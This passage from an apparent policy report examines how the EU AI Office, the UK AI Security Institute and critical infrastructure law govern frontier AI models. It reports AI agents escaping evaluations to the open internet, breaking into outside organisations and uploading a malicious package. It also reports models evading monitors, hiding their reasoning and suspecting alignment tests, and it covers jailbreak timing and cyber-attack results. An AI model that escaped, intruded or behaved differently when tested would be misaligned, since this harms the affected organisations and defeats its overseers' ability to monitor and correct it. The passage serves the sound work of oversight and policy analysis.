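| 91 | Request documents and information | Request must state its purpose and deadline | Several rounds since August |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, including through its source code | Existing information is insufficient, or officials are investigating a systemic risk | None announced |
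| 93 | Require compliance or mitigation, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Mitigation needs a serious concern arising from an evaluation | None announced |
| 101 | Fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Provider acted intentionally or negligently | None |

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what access to a model can include. The European Commission can ask for a connection to the model, its weights, its source code or the servers that host it, up to every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would show what the testers tried. Independent experts can do the work for the Commission, which has to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any developer in the past 12 months. That rule is sensible but may be awkward, because the people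 best able to test frontier models have often worked for the companies that make them.

Under the same regulation, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. It can keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act. This power is the closest European equivalent to the letter that the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic in June. A developer might have grounds to challenge it, because the Act's section on general-purpose models, as adopted in 2024, doesn't mention interim measures, and an implementing regulation may only fill in details of the law.

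Imposing a fine takes longer. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The Commission has five years from the offence to impose a fine, and each new investigative step restarts that period, up to ten years in total. Anthropic had no comparable chance to respond before the Commerce Department's order took effect.

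Under Article 101, a developer who ignores an information request or refuses access can be fined up to 3% of turnover, the same ceiling as for any other breach. Christoph mistakenly gives a lower ceiling for these failures, of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion.

On its help page for the AI Act, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its "first tool of choice" and says its formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough. Under Article 93, it can also make a company's commitments legally binding and then close the matter.

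### Why Brussels could not demand Mythos in the spring

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, the Commission had no power to compel access to any model. Article 55 already bound Anthropic if the model was on the EU market, but officials could only ask for access. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was in an even weaker position because it mainly advises EU institutions and member states on matters such as network security, and the AI Act gives it no right to test models.

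The Commission did not yet have the powers it would gain in August, and even with them it would have had to show that Anthropic had placed Mythos Preview on the EU market. The eleven launch partners of Project Glasswing were all American. If the 40 or so other organisations were too, and nobody used the model in Europe, there was no European product to inspect. If one European company had access, the Commission could have argued that a single commercial supply, even a free one, was enough. Anthropic could have answered that a limited preview counted as testing before release.

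*The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 does not state this, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model suggests otherwise because it excludes models still in development. A developer's early notice to the Commission may lead to discussions about an unreleased model, and an interim measure might stop its launch, but neither gives the Commission a right to test it.

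Anthropic's June release greatly strengthened the Commission's position, because Fable 5 went on general sale with the same weights as Mythos 5. If "model" in the AI Act means the weights, which is the natural reading, then selling Fable 5 to Europeans also put the model behind Mythos 5 on the EU market. The Office could use Article 92 to ask for Fable 5 with its classifiers switched off, as Anthropic's own staff can run it, which would effectively give the Office Mythos 5. The argument depends on which models Anthropic sells in Europe. According to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), the Commission declined in September to say which versions of the companies' models were available there.

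The AI Act does not cover a model that no one supplies in Europe, however dangerous it is to Europeans. If a criminal in another country used such a model to shut down a hospital in Lyon, the Commission would have no provider to regulate. Withdrawing a model from the EU market, the sanction of last resort, has the same limit. It protects European customers from a bad product, but the developer keeps the weights and people outside the EU can go on using the model.

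### How ENISA came to test Mythos 5

ENISA eventually got access by agreement. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, warning that EU cybersecurity rules were not ready for such models and asking for ENISA to be given access. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. In June, Anthropic agreed in principle to give ENISA access. The Commission confirmed access on 10 September, five months after the original announcement, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

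ENISA was by then also testing GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September. OpenAI provided access in about a week, while Anthropic had taken months. The US export controls explain only a little of the difference. Anthropic could not lawfully have given Mythos 5 to a foreign agency without a licence from 12 to 30 June, but it could have done so for more than two other months. Anthropic had also restricted Mythos to a small group, whereas OpenAI had already released Astra and so had less to decide.

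Article 92 of the AI Act gives the AI Office the power to examine models, while Article 55 sets obligations for developers. The Next Web wrongly credits Article 55 with letting regulators examine models, and treats ENISA's access as one of the first clear examples of the Act at work. The Commission could begin using the Article 92 power in August, but has not said whether the approaching date led Anthropic to act sooner. Anthropic promised access before the power took effect and kept that promise afterwards, so the timing does not settle the question.

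An agreement also lets the company set the terms. Neither side has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received, and results could differ greatly with the safeguards on or off. Anthropic had meanwhile moved on to Mythos 5.1, which ENISA still could not access, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026). Under Article 92, the Commission would specify the access and the deadline in a decision, and could fine the company for refusing.

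ENISA's testing is also limited by its expertise, which is in finding software vulnerabilities and gives it some insight into cyber offence. The day before the Commission confirmed the access, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during misconfigured evaluations, and that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Measuring how likely the model was to do this unasked would require a propensity evaluation.

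Chinese open-weight models are much easier to examine because anyone can download the weights without the developer's permission. ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are testing those models as well (Stanciuc, 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*).

### The first requests for information

The Commission probably first used its new powers on Monday 24 August 2026, when it sent requests for information to providers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives that date, and he was well placed to know, as a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, from 26 August, quotes Virkkunen and says the Commission acted "this week". TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a Spanish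 blog post, gives 1 September, but as the day the Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing.

The Spanish post mentions more than thirty providers, but Euractiv reports that this figure counts the companies that were asked about copyright, which had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries. The safety questions went only to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen did not name them, and said the Commission had left out some providers because it had already been in close contact with them.

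On safety, the Commission asked about:

- cybersecurity and physical protection, including how developers prevent "humans or AI", in Virkkunen's phrase, from stealing a model
- how much access developers give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

The first topic is unusual because it covers the possibility that a model could copy itself out of its developer's systems without permission. No American agency has asked developers about this under a law written for frontier models.

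Each letter was titled "Simple request for information". EU competition law uses the same term for a request that a company may decline to answer, although it can be fined for a misleading reply. Euractiv describes a similar process for these letters, in which a company that does not reply gets a second request and then a fine.

The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report of 14 October, says the Office wrote to both companies after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. By late November it had sent further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to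 a Rapporteur article summarised in Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said officials had only sent requests and were still assessing the replies. The companies' best defence is the exemption for research before release, since the agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment, and the word "development" in Article 55 gives that argument some support.

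### What national security leaves to member states

Article 2(3) of the AI Act leaves member states' national security powers untouched and exempts AI systems only if they are marketed or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. If a French intelligence service commissioned a version of a model for its own analysts, the Act would not cover that system. If the developer also sold the underlying model to hospitals, it would keep all its duties for that model, because the model would have a civilian use too.

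The AI Office can still consider threats from hostile states despite the exclusion. The Code's list of risks includes cyber offence, whoever the attacker is, and the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public security. But the Commission could not copy what the Pentagon did to Anthropic. Each of the 27 governments decides whether its defence ministry buys Claude and on what terms, and their decisions could differ.

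Only the Commission can use Article 92 to examine a model, though a national market surveillance authority can ask it to do so when that would help with the authority's own work. A government is responsible for its national security, but it has no right under the Act to inspect a model's weights itself, even if it fears espionage. It would need a national law, an agreement with the developer or help from an ally that already has access.

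### Whether the office is too small

Figures for the AI Office's staff range from 36 to 71, mostly because they count different things. The Next Web reports that the team that began enforcement had 36 people. A *New York Times* report, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, puts the Office's AI safety unit at about 40. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports a combined 71 for the safety unit, which covers the most advanced models, and the regulation and compliance unit. These figures are consistent if each unit has a little under 40 people. The Commission expects to add around 40 posts across the two units during 2027, bringing the total to about 110. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

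Critics in Parliament include Axel Voss, a German conservative and an ally of the Commission's president, who said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In an open letter signed by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Pour Demain and two other organisations complain, Uuk reports, that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They say the EU needs the capacity to verify claims about things like computing power and test results. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

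The Commission can answer that it has help beyond its own staff. It has the 60 experts of the scientific panel, can hire independent evaluators, and has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying AI systems, as lead scientific adviser. It has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on others' models. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

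These answers are good for some of the Office's work. A few dozen officials can write questions, read the replies and notice when a company's documents contradict each other, and few companies develop the most advanced models. Four months without a fine also proves little. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened proceedings within months of starting to enforce the Digital Services Act, its law for large online platforms, but imposed no fines in the first year.

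The critics are right about testing. To check a company's claim that its model is safe, the Office would need skilled evaluators to spend weeks drawing out the model's abilities, and by then the company might have released a successor. The scientific panel's members have other jobs, and Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified for frontier models as even smaller than the Office's own staff. The Office has a legal right to the access that its American counterparts must negotiate for, but it has not announced using that right.

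More staff would not solve every problem, because the AI Office is a department of the Commission, and politicians as well as inspectors decide whether to impose fines or recalls. The *New York Times* reported that the commissioners were undecided in September about whether to regulate AI more firmly, given the harm it might do to Europe if other countries did not follow. The US government has also increasingly treated European technology rules as a trade dispute, The Next Web notes, and any recall the Commission is likely to consider would affect an American company first.

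## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has roughly the opposite problem to the EU's understaffed AI Office. It has more than a hundred technical experts, according to AI minister Kanishka Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), but no legal right to access a model. Its staff can test only what companies agree to show them. AISI "is not a regulator", as the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee states in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Its staff can advise a developer to fix a problem and tell ministers if it doesn't, but they cannot order anyone to delay a release.

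### From safety to security

Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at the international summit he hosted at Bletchley Park. It grew out of a taskforce that the government had set up that spring with £100 million. Its first remit ranged from bias and misinformation to the remote possibility of humanity losing control of AI. Sunak placed the institute inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. At the summit, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, but the agreement was not legally binding.

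On 14 February 2025 the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a Commons committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks "with security implications". He gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples.

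The government removed some work from the institute's remit, saying it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", as eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reports. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and closer ties with the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

Loss of control remained among the government's concerns. All of Kyle's examples in the letter involve people misusing AI, but in his statement to Parliament the same day, he said the government also had to consider risks "from the models themselves" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He cited an international scientific report led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

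The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, saw the change as a turn towards the military. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) argues that the partnership with the defence laboratory shifted attention to using frontier AI in defence and national security, where the models' vulnerabilities could become a threat.

The new name changed the institute's partners and priorities, and perhaps how other governments saw it. It brought no legal powers, unlike the American decision to treat models as exports.

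### How the institute gets its models

Companies have practical reasons to cooperate. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI's testers have found dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models. Developers can fix these before customers or criminals find them. A company can also say that a government has tested its product. The government's press release announcing the institute's renaming (DSIT, 2025) quoted a promise from Anthropic to keep working closely with the institute.

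That promise held until September 2026. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for a set of US organisations without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute, as Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that week. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished with them.

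According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the US review was meant to come first so that American systems could be secured before partners got the models. A senior official said the rule applied "because they're American companies" and had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, US officials had either finished reviewing Astra very quickly or not applied the policy to it. The unpublished US framework had left open whether developers could still share their models with allied governments. The episode partly answered this by showing that they could unless the White House asked them not to.

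AISI had no formal way to respond. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. The institute could still have tested Opus 5.5 after release as an ordinary customer, with the safeguards on, and anyone can test a model with open weights. But it would have learned little from either about Mythos 5.1, which no British organisation could buy.

Ministers had to solve the problem through diplomacy. Narayan lobbied Washington, and on 11 October, 17 days after the request became public, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped it. Narayan confirmed this the next day and said he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said one had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when relying on someone else's technology (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI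 and Anthropic models before release*). Access seems to have resumed, because AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November.

This is the closest example of a company refusing an agency that has no statutory powers. AISI's expertise had earned it earlier access than the EU's cybersecurity agency got, but that expertise did not help once the White House objected. However, the companies did not refuse on their own initiative, and the White House request was itself informal. The episode therefore mostly shows that informal pressure from a government with export controls outweighs companies' goodwill towards a government without them.

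### What the 2026 tests measured

The institute's best-known results of the year concern hacking. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) covers two kinds of test. In the first, called capture the flag, a model has to break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could solve before April 2025.

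The second kind is closer to a real attack. In a simulation called "The Last Ones", the model starts outside a company's network and must complete a 32-step attack to take it over fully. AISI estimates this would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

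A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that involves industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before.

The increase from three successes to six is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. A model with a 45% success rate would succeed three or fewer times in about a quarter of sets of ten attempts, and six or more times about as often. The completion of "Cooling Tower" is stronger evidence, because no earlier model had managed it.

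The simulations also had no active defenders or security monitoring, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* points out. The results therefore don't show that Mythos could take over a large bank, but a small hospital with old software and no security team may look rather like the simulation.

AISI also tests safeguards. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, about a 40-fold increase (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. Several hours of expert work would deter a casual criminal, but hardly a foreign intelligence service.

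The third strand of work is about whether people can tell what a model is doing. In May 2026 the institute published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews with experts. It examines how checks on a model's tendencies before release, monitoring during use, and investigation after something goes wrong could each get worse as models improve.

The December follow-up, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, suggests that some of this has already happened. AISI's researchers found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that recent ones got past monitors more often in simulated tests. They concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

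According to the December report, the pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This is a problem for anyone who wants to write propensity evaluations into law. If the model nearly always suspects a test, good behaviour tells testers less about how it behaves otherwise, and a statute requiring a passing score would be of little use. Testers who can change their methods every few months can deal with this better than legislators can.

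None of these numbers has any legal effect in Britain, so a developer's legal duties don't change if AISI reports that its model took over a simulated company. By contrast, a high benchmark score can bring a model within the American scheme or the EU's systemic-risk category.

### Whether the new label narrowed the work

Judging by what the institute publishes, the security label led it to drop bias and freedom of speech in 2025, as the government had said it would, but not loss of control. By late 2026, loss of control was arguably its most prominent subject. AISI supports outside research on alignment through the Alignment Project, and its testers have found agents taking actions that nobody asked for.

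On 29 November 2026 the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), raised two concerns in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that do not depend on a hostile state or a criminal. They said that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they were highly uncertain about this. They also said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

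Some social research also survived the institute's change of name from "safety" to "security". In June 2026, a team working on human influence released RealityTest, which checks in five languages whether an AI system says it is an AI when asked. The test is related to fraud, so it fits the security label, but it would have fitted the safety label just as well.

AI Now's worry is harder to assess from outside, because an institute that works closely with defence agencies will not publish all of that work. The published record shows that the label did not displace research on loss of control, but it does not show how much staff time goes to classified projects.

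An institute without a statute can keep working on a subject like loss of control, whatever the institute is called, because its staff can decide that the subject matters. But a minister can change its remit just as easily. Kyle dropped bias from the remit in a speech, and a successor could drop loss of control the same way.

### A law for buying AI companies

The British government does have one strong national security power over AI firms, and it has nothing to do with AISI. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers examine, and if necessary block, deals that could harm national security. It works in two ways:

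- **Mandatory notification.** A buyer who wants more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive sectors must tell the government first. The law began with 17 sectors, including AI. The AI sector covers companies working on identifying people or objects, advanced robotics or cybersecurity. A deal that goes ahead without approval is void, and the buyer can face a fine of up to 5% of worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher.
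- **Call-in.** Ministers can review other deals on their own initiative, up to five years after completion. They can attach conditions, block a deal or order the parties to undo it.

The rules apply to buyers of any nationality and cover assets such as source code and algorithms. A buyer can gain control of an asset just by acquiring a right to use it. In 2022 ministers stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. They could probably use the same power to stop a British developer from licensing a model's weights to a buyer they distrusted.

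Ministers could not use their power to block deals to stop a model's release. If a foreign fund wants to buy 30% of a British company that builds AI for cybersecurity, it has to notify the government and wait. But if the company posts its model's weights on the internet, the fund can download them for free, like anyone else, and ministers have no deal to block.

A minister who treated each business subscription to a model as a right to use an asset would be stretching the law at least as much as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did when he treated access as an export. Parliament wrote the Act for screening particular buyers, and the government would have to examine customers deal by deal. The power is also of little use against the models that worry AISI most, because companies in the US and China develop most of them and no acquisition needs to take place in Britain.

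### The frontier AI law that has not arrived

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which set out its legislative plans, the government said it would seek "appropriate legislation". More than two years later, the Commons committee reported that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

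Ministers now talk more urgently. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said in his October speech, and the government is considering whether to cover loss of control in its bill on the resilience of essential services (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). On 30 November Burnham gave a parliamentary committee four principles:

1. People must be able to control AI at every level, see when it goes wrong and intervene.
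2. Developers must tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risk, possibly from inside the laboratories.
4. Governments should try to get the most benefit from AI while closing down the risks.

The second and third would require most of what a frontier AI law would contain. But Burnham presented them as the start of a conversation about global guardrails ahead of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The one frontier AI bill aimed directly at development was a private member's bill sponsored by Labour backbencher Alex Sobel and drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. It would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain. Private members' bills seldom pass without government support.

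The Commons committee makes the fullest case for legislation. It lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including no statutory access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt a deployment. It argues that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI sees a model before release, or that anything happens when AISI's assessment differs from the company's. The second point is stronger. September's problem over access lasted weeks, but a developer could still sell a model even if AISI concluded that it was too dangerous.

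Accountability is another reason for a statute. Companies now decide what testers see and often what the public may read about it. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, reminded Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report. A statute could settle who may publish what, and would make it harder for a minister to redirect the institute with a speech.

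One argument for keeping the institute's work voluntary is that developers who trust AISI can give it early versions of models, models with weaker safeguards, and conversations with their engineers. A company compelled to cooperate would probably involve its lawyers and hand over only what the law required. The chance to test unreleased models also helps the institute recruit people who could earn far more elsewhere.

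That argument is good against making AISI a regulator, but weaker against giving it a right of access. Britain already separates the two roles in aviation, where the Air Accidents Investigation Branch can demand evidence but does not punish airlines, and a different body regulates them. Parliament could similarly let AISI examine any frontier model sold in Britain and leave fines and bans to another body. Developers would still worry about what AISI told the regulator, but less than if AISI could fine them itself.

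Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make the institute less dependent on early access. They want it to lead research on verifying developers' claims and to help build a British industry of independent evaluators, for instance by turning Inspect, its free testing software, into a common standard. Both are sensible uses of a hundred experts, but neither replaces access to the models, which independent evaluators need too.

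The hardest objection to a statute is jurisdiction. A right to examine models sold in Britain would have covered Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol from the day of their release, a real improvement on what happened in September. It would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic wasn't offering to anyone in Britain. And if the White House had backed its request with an export control letter, Anthropic and OpenAI could not have sold their models in Britain without breaking either American or British law, and they would probably have given up the British market.

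## Critical infrastructure rules in the UK, the EU and the US

If an American order stopped AI companies from serving the British market, AISI would have fewer models to test, but paying customers would notice first. Some of those customers are banks, hospitals and utilities, which are expected under critical infrastructure law to cope with disruption. A hospital must keep its wards running whether the cause is a cyberattack, a power cut or the loss of an American AI service.

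### Attack, component and outage

A frontier model can cause trouble for a hospital in three ways. A criminal can use the model to break into the hospital's network. A model installed in the hospital's own systems, perhaps to sort scans by urgency, can make mistakes or do something nobody asked for. Or the hospital can come to depend on a model run by an outside company and then lose access to it.

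A hospital that uses a frontier model over the internet faces both of the last two risks, but each can occur without the other. A bank that downloads an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.7 and runs it on its own computers has a component that might go wrong, but no supplier can switch it off. Customers lost Fable 5 on 12 June because Anthropic turned it off, although the model was working.

The UK's main critical infrastructure law is the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018. The EU has the NIS2 Directive, which covers many sectors, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers finance. The US has separate rules for each sector and the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA).

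| | A criminal attacks with the model | The operator runs the model in its own systems | The operator depends on another company's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | The operator under attack | The operator | The operator, and any supplier that officials have designated |
| UK | NIS Regulations, or financial rules for banks | The same | Critical third parties regime, for finance only |
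| EU | NIS2, or DORA for financial firms | The same | DORA oversight of designated suppliers |
| US | Sector rules and CIRCIA | Sector rules | Examinations of banks' suppliers |

### Britain's data centres and the resilience bill

In September 2024 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, a group that already included power, water and the emergency services. Data centre operators got a dedicated team of officials and quicker help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). But the designation was an administrative decision, not a statutory one, so it created no duties and gave no one the power to inspect a data centre or fine its owner.

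The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add the duties by amending the NIS Regulations. The existing regulations require operators in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure to secure their computer systems and report incidents that significantly disrupt their services. According to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*, the regulations follow an "all-hazards" approach, so they cover equipment failure and human error as well as hacking. Twelve regulators oversee compliance. The health department covers English hospitals, for example, and the energy regulator Ofgem helps to supervise electricity companies. The regulations don't cover banks because the financial regulators have their own rules.

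The bill would extend the regulations to four more groups:

- **Data centres** above a certain size, with the communications regulator Ofcom in charge.
- **Managed service providers**, which run other organisations' IT and often have deep access to their systems.
- **Large load controllers**, which manage electricity demand from things like car chargers.
- **Critical suppliers**, which regulators could designate one at a time. In June 2024 an attack on a company that ran blood tests for the NHS led to more than 11,000 postponed appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death.

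Only the last group, critical suppliers, would naturally include a company like Anthropic. Ofcom could check a data centre's locks, cooling and power supply without considering which models ran inside it, and every data centre that served Fable 5 may have been in perfect order on 12 June. But if hospitals came to rely on one company's model, the health regulator could designate that company as a critical supplier. An American company would not necessarily be exempt. Travers Smith's briefing *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the bill's new categories apply to companies that provide the relevant services in the UK, wherever they are established.

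The bill would also require earlier reporting. At present a hospital need not report hackers who have got into its network but have not yet locked it. Under the bill it would have to send a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 if the breach could have a significant impact. The NCSC would receive both. Data centres and digital and managed service providers would also have to identify the customers the incident had probably harmed and keep them informed (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026).

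### How AI got into the bill

The bill began as an ordinary cybersecurity measure, and MPs of different parties have tried to add AI provisions to it. In February 2026 the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer proposed that incident reports should state whether a machine-learning system had failed in a way new to the sector, even if someone had prevented the harm (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). Labour's Alex Sobel proposed "last-resort powers" for ministers to order data centres, or AI systems in them, to be shut down during an emergency (ControlAI, *Alex Sobel's amendment*).

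Members of the House of Lords called for similar emergency powers in September. Howse (2026) reports in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were by then exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks.

A kill switch is meant for cases where the model is the danger, but it could make the problem of dependence worse. The same data centre may hold an AI system and a hospital's patient records, and shutting it down would cause the kind of disruption the rest of the bill is supposed to prevent. Turning off a single AI system is less drastic, but somebody may be relying on that too. Kelly (2026) argues in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that British firms also need to reduce their reliance on foreign technology.

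On 16 June, four days after Fable 5 disappeared, MPs voted 255 to 77 against a clause that would have made the government publish a strategy on foreign interference and reliance on foreign technologies, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The strategy might have made ministers say what they would do if another model disappeared, though it would not have brought Fable 5 back.

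In a written statement on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) said ministers were considering how the bill could cover loss of control as well as AI-enabled hacking, for example through the reporting of near misses. He also announced work on how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. A week later the government put forward an amendment meant to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, leaving the detail to later regulations and consultation (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

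Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If that reading is right, a law about water companies and hospitals could provide the statutory right of access that AISI lacks. Smith's complaint about foreign companies is weaker than the one about discretion, since British infrastructure law already applies to foreign suppliers that serve the UK. Ministers would, however, decide much of the clause's meaning in regulations, which Parliament can reject but normally cannot amend.

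None of this was law by early December 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take up the Commons' response on 7 December. Royal Assent would not bring most of the new duties into force, because the rules on data centres, critical suppliers, incident reports and emergency directions all need further regulations. The Lords' National Resilience Committee complains that the bill still lacks necessary security standards. The committee urges ministers to widen the bill's scope and give regulators enough staff and money (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*).

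### Britain's critical third parties

British financial regulators can already supervise some of the technology companies that banks depend on. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Bank of England can then make rules for the supplier, demand information from it and investigate it (HM Treasury, 2024).

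The regime began on 1 January 2025 but applied to no companies until the Treasury made its first designations in July 2026, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's briefing *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*. The designations took effect on 13 July and covered the British or European arms of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Oracle. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* says that oversight covers only the systemic services these companies provide to finance, and that banks remain responsible for managing their suppliers.

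Designated companies must follow six fundamental rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. The rules resemble the broad principles that apply to banks, such as acting with integrity and being open with regulators.

In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, partly because banks rely on so few suppliers. A large cloud outage in October 2025 had hit many financial firms at once, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The Treasury designated four cloud companies but no specialist AI developer. The committee welcomed the choice but said the government might have to consider specific AI firms as banks use more AI, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the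 critical third parties regime* (2026).

The Treasury's caution is defensible so far, because a bank that loses a language model can usually fall back on people or another model, whereas losing its cloud provider may leave it unable to take payments at all. Some banks will lose that fallback before most do.

### NIS2 and DORA in the EU

The NIS2 Directive of 2022 covers 18 sectors, including energy, hospitals, food and waste. According to Travers Smith, it is wider and more prescriptive than the British bill. Organisations must manage risks to their systems, including those from suppliers. After a significant incident, they must send an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Fines for the most important organisations can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Member states had to write the directive into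 national law by October 2024, but most missed the deadline.

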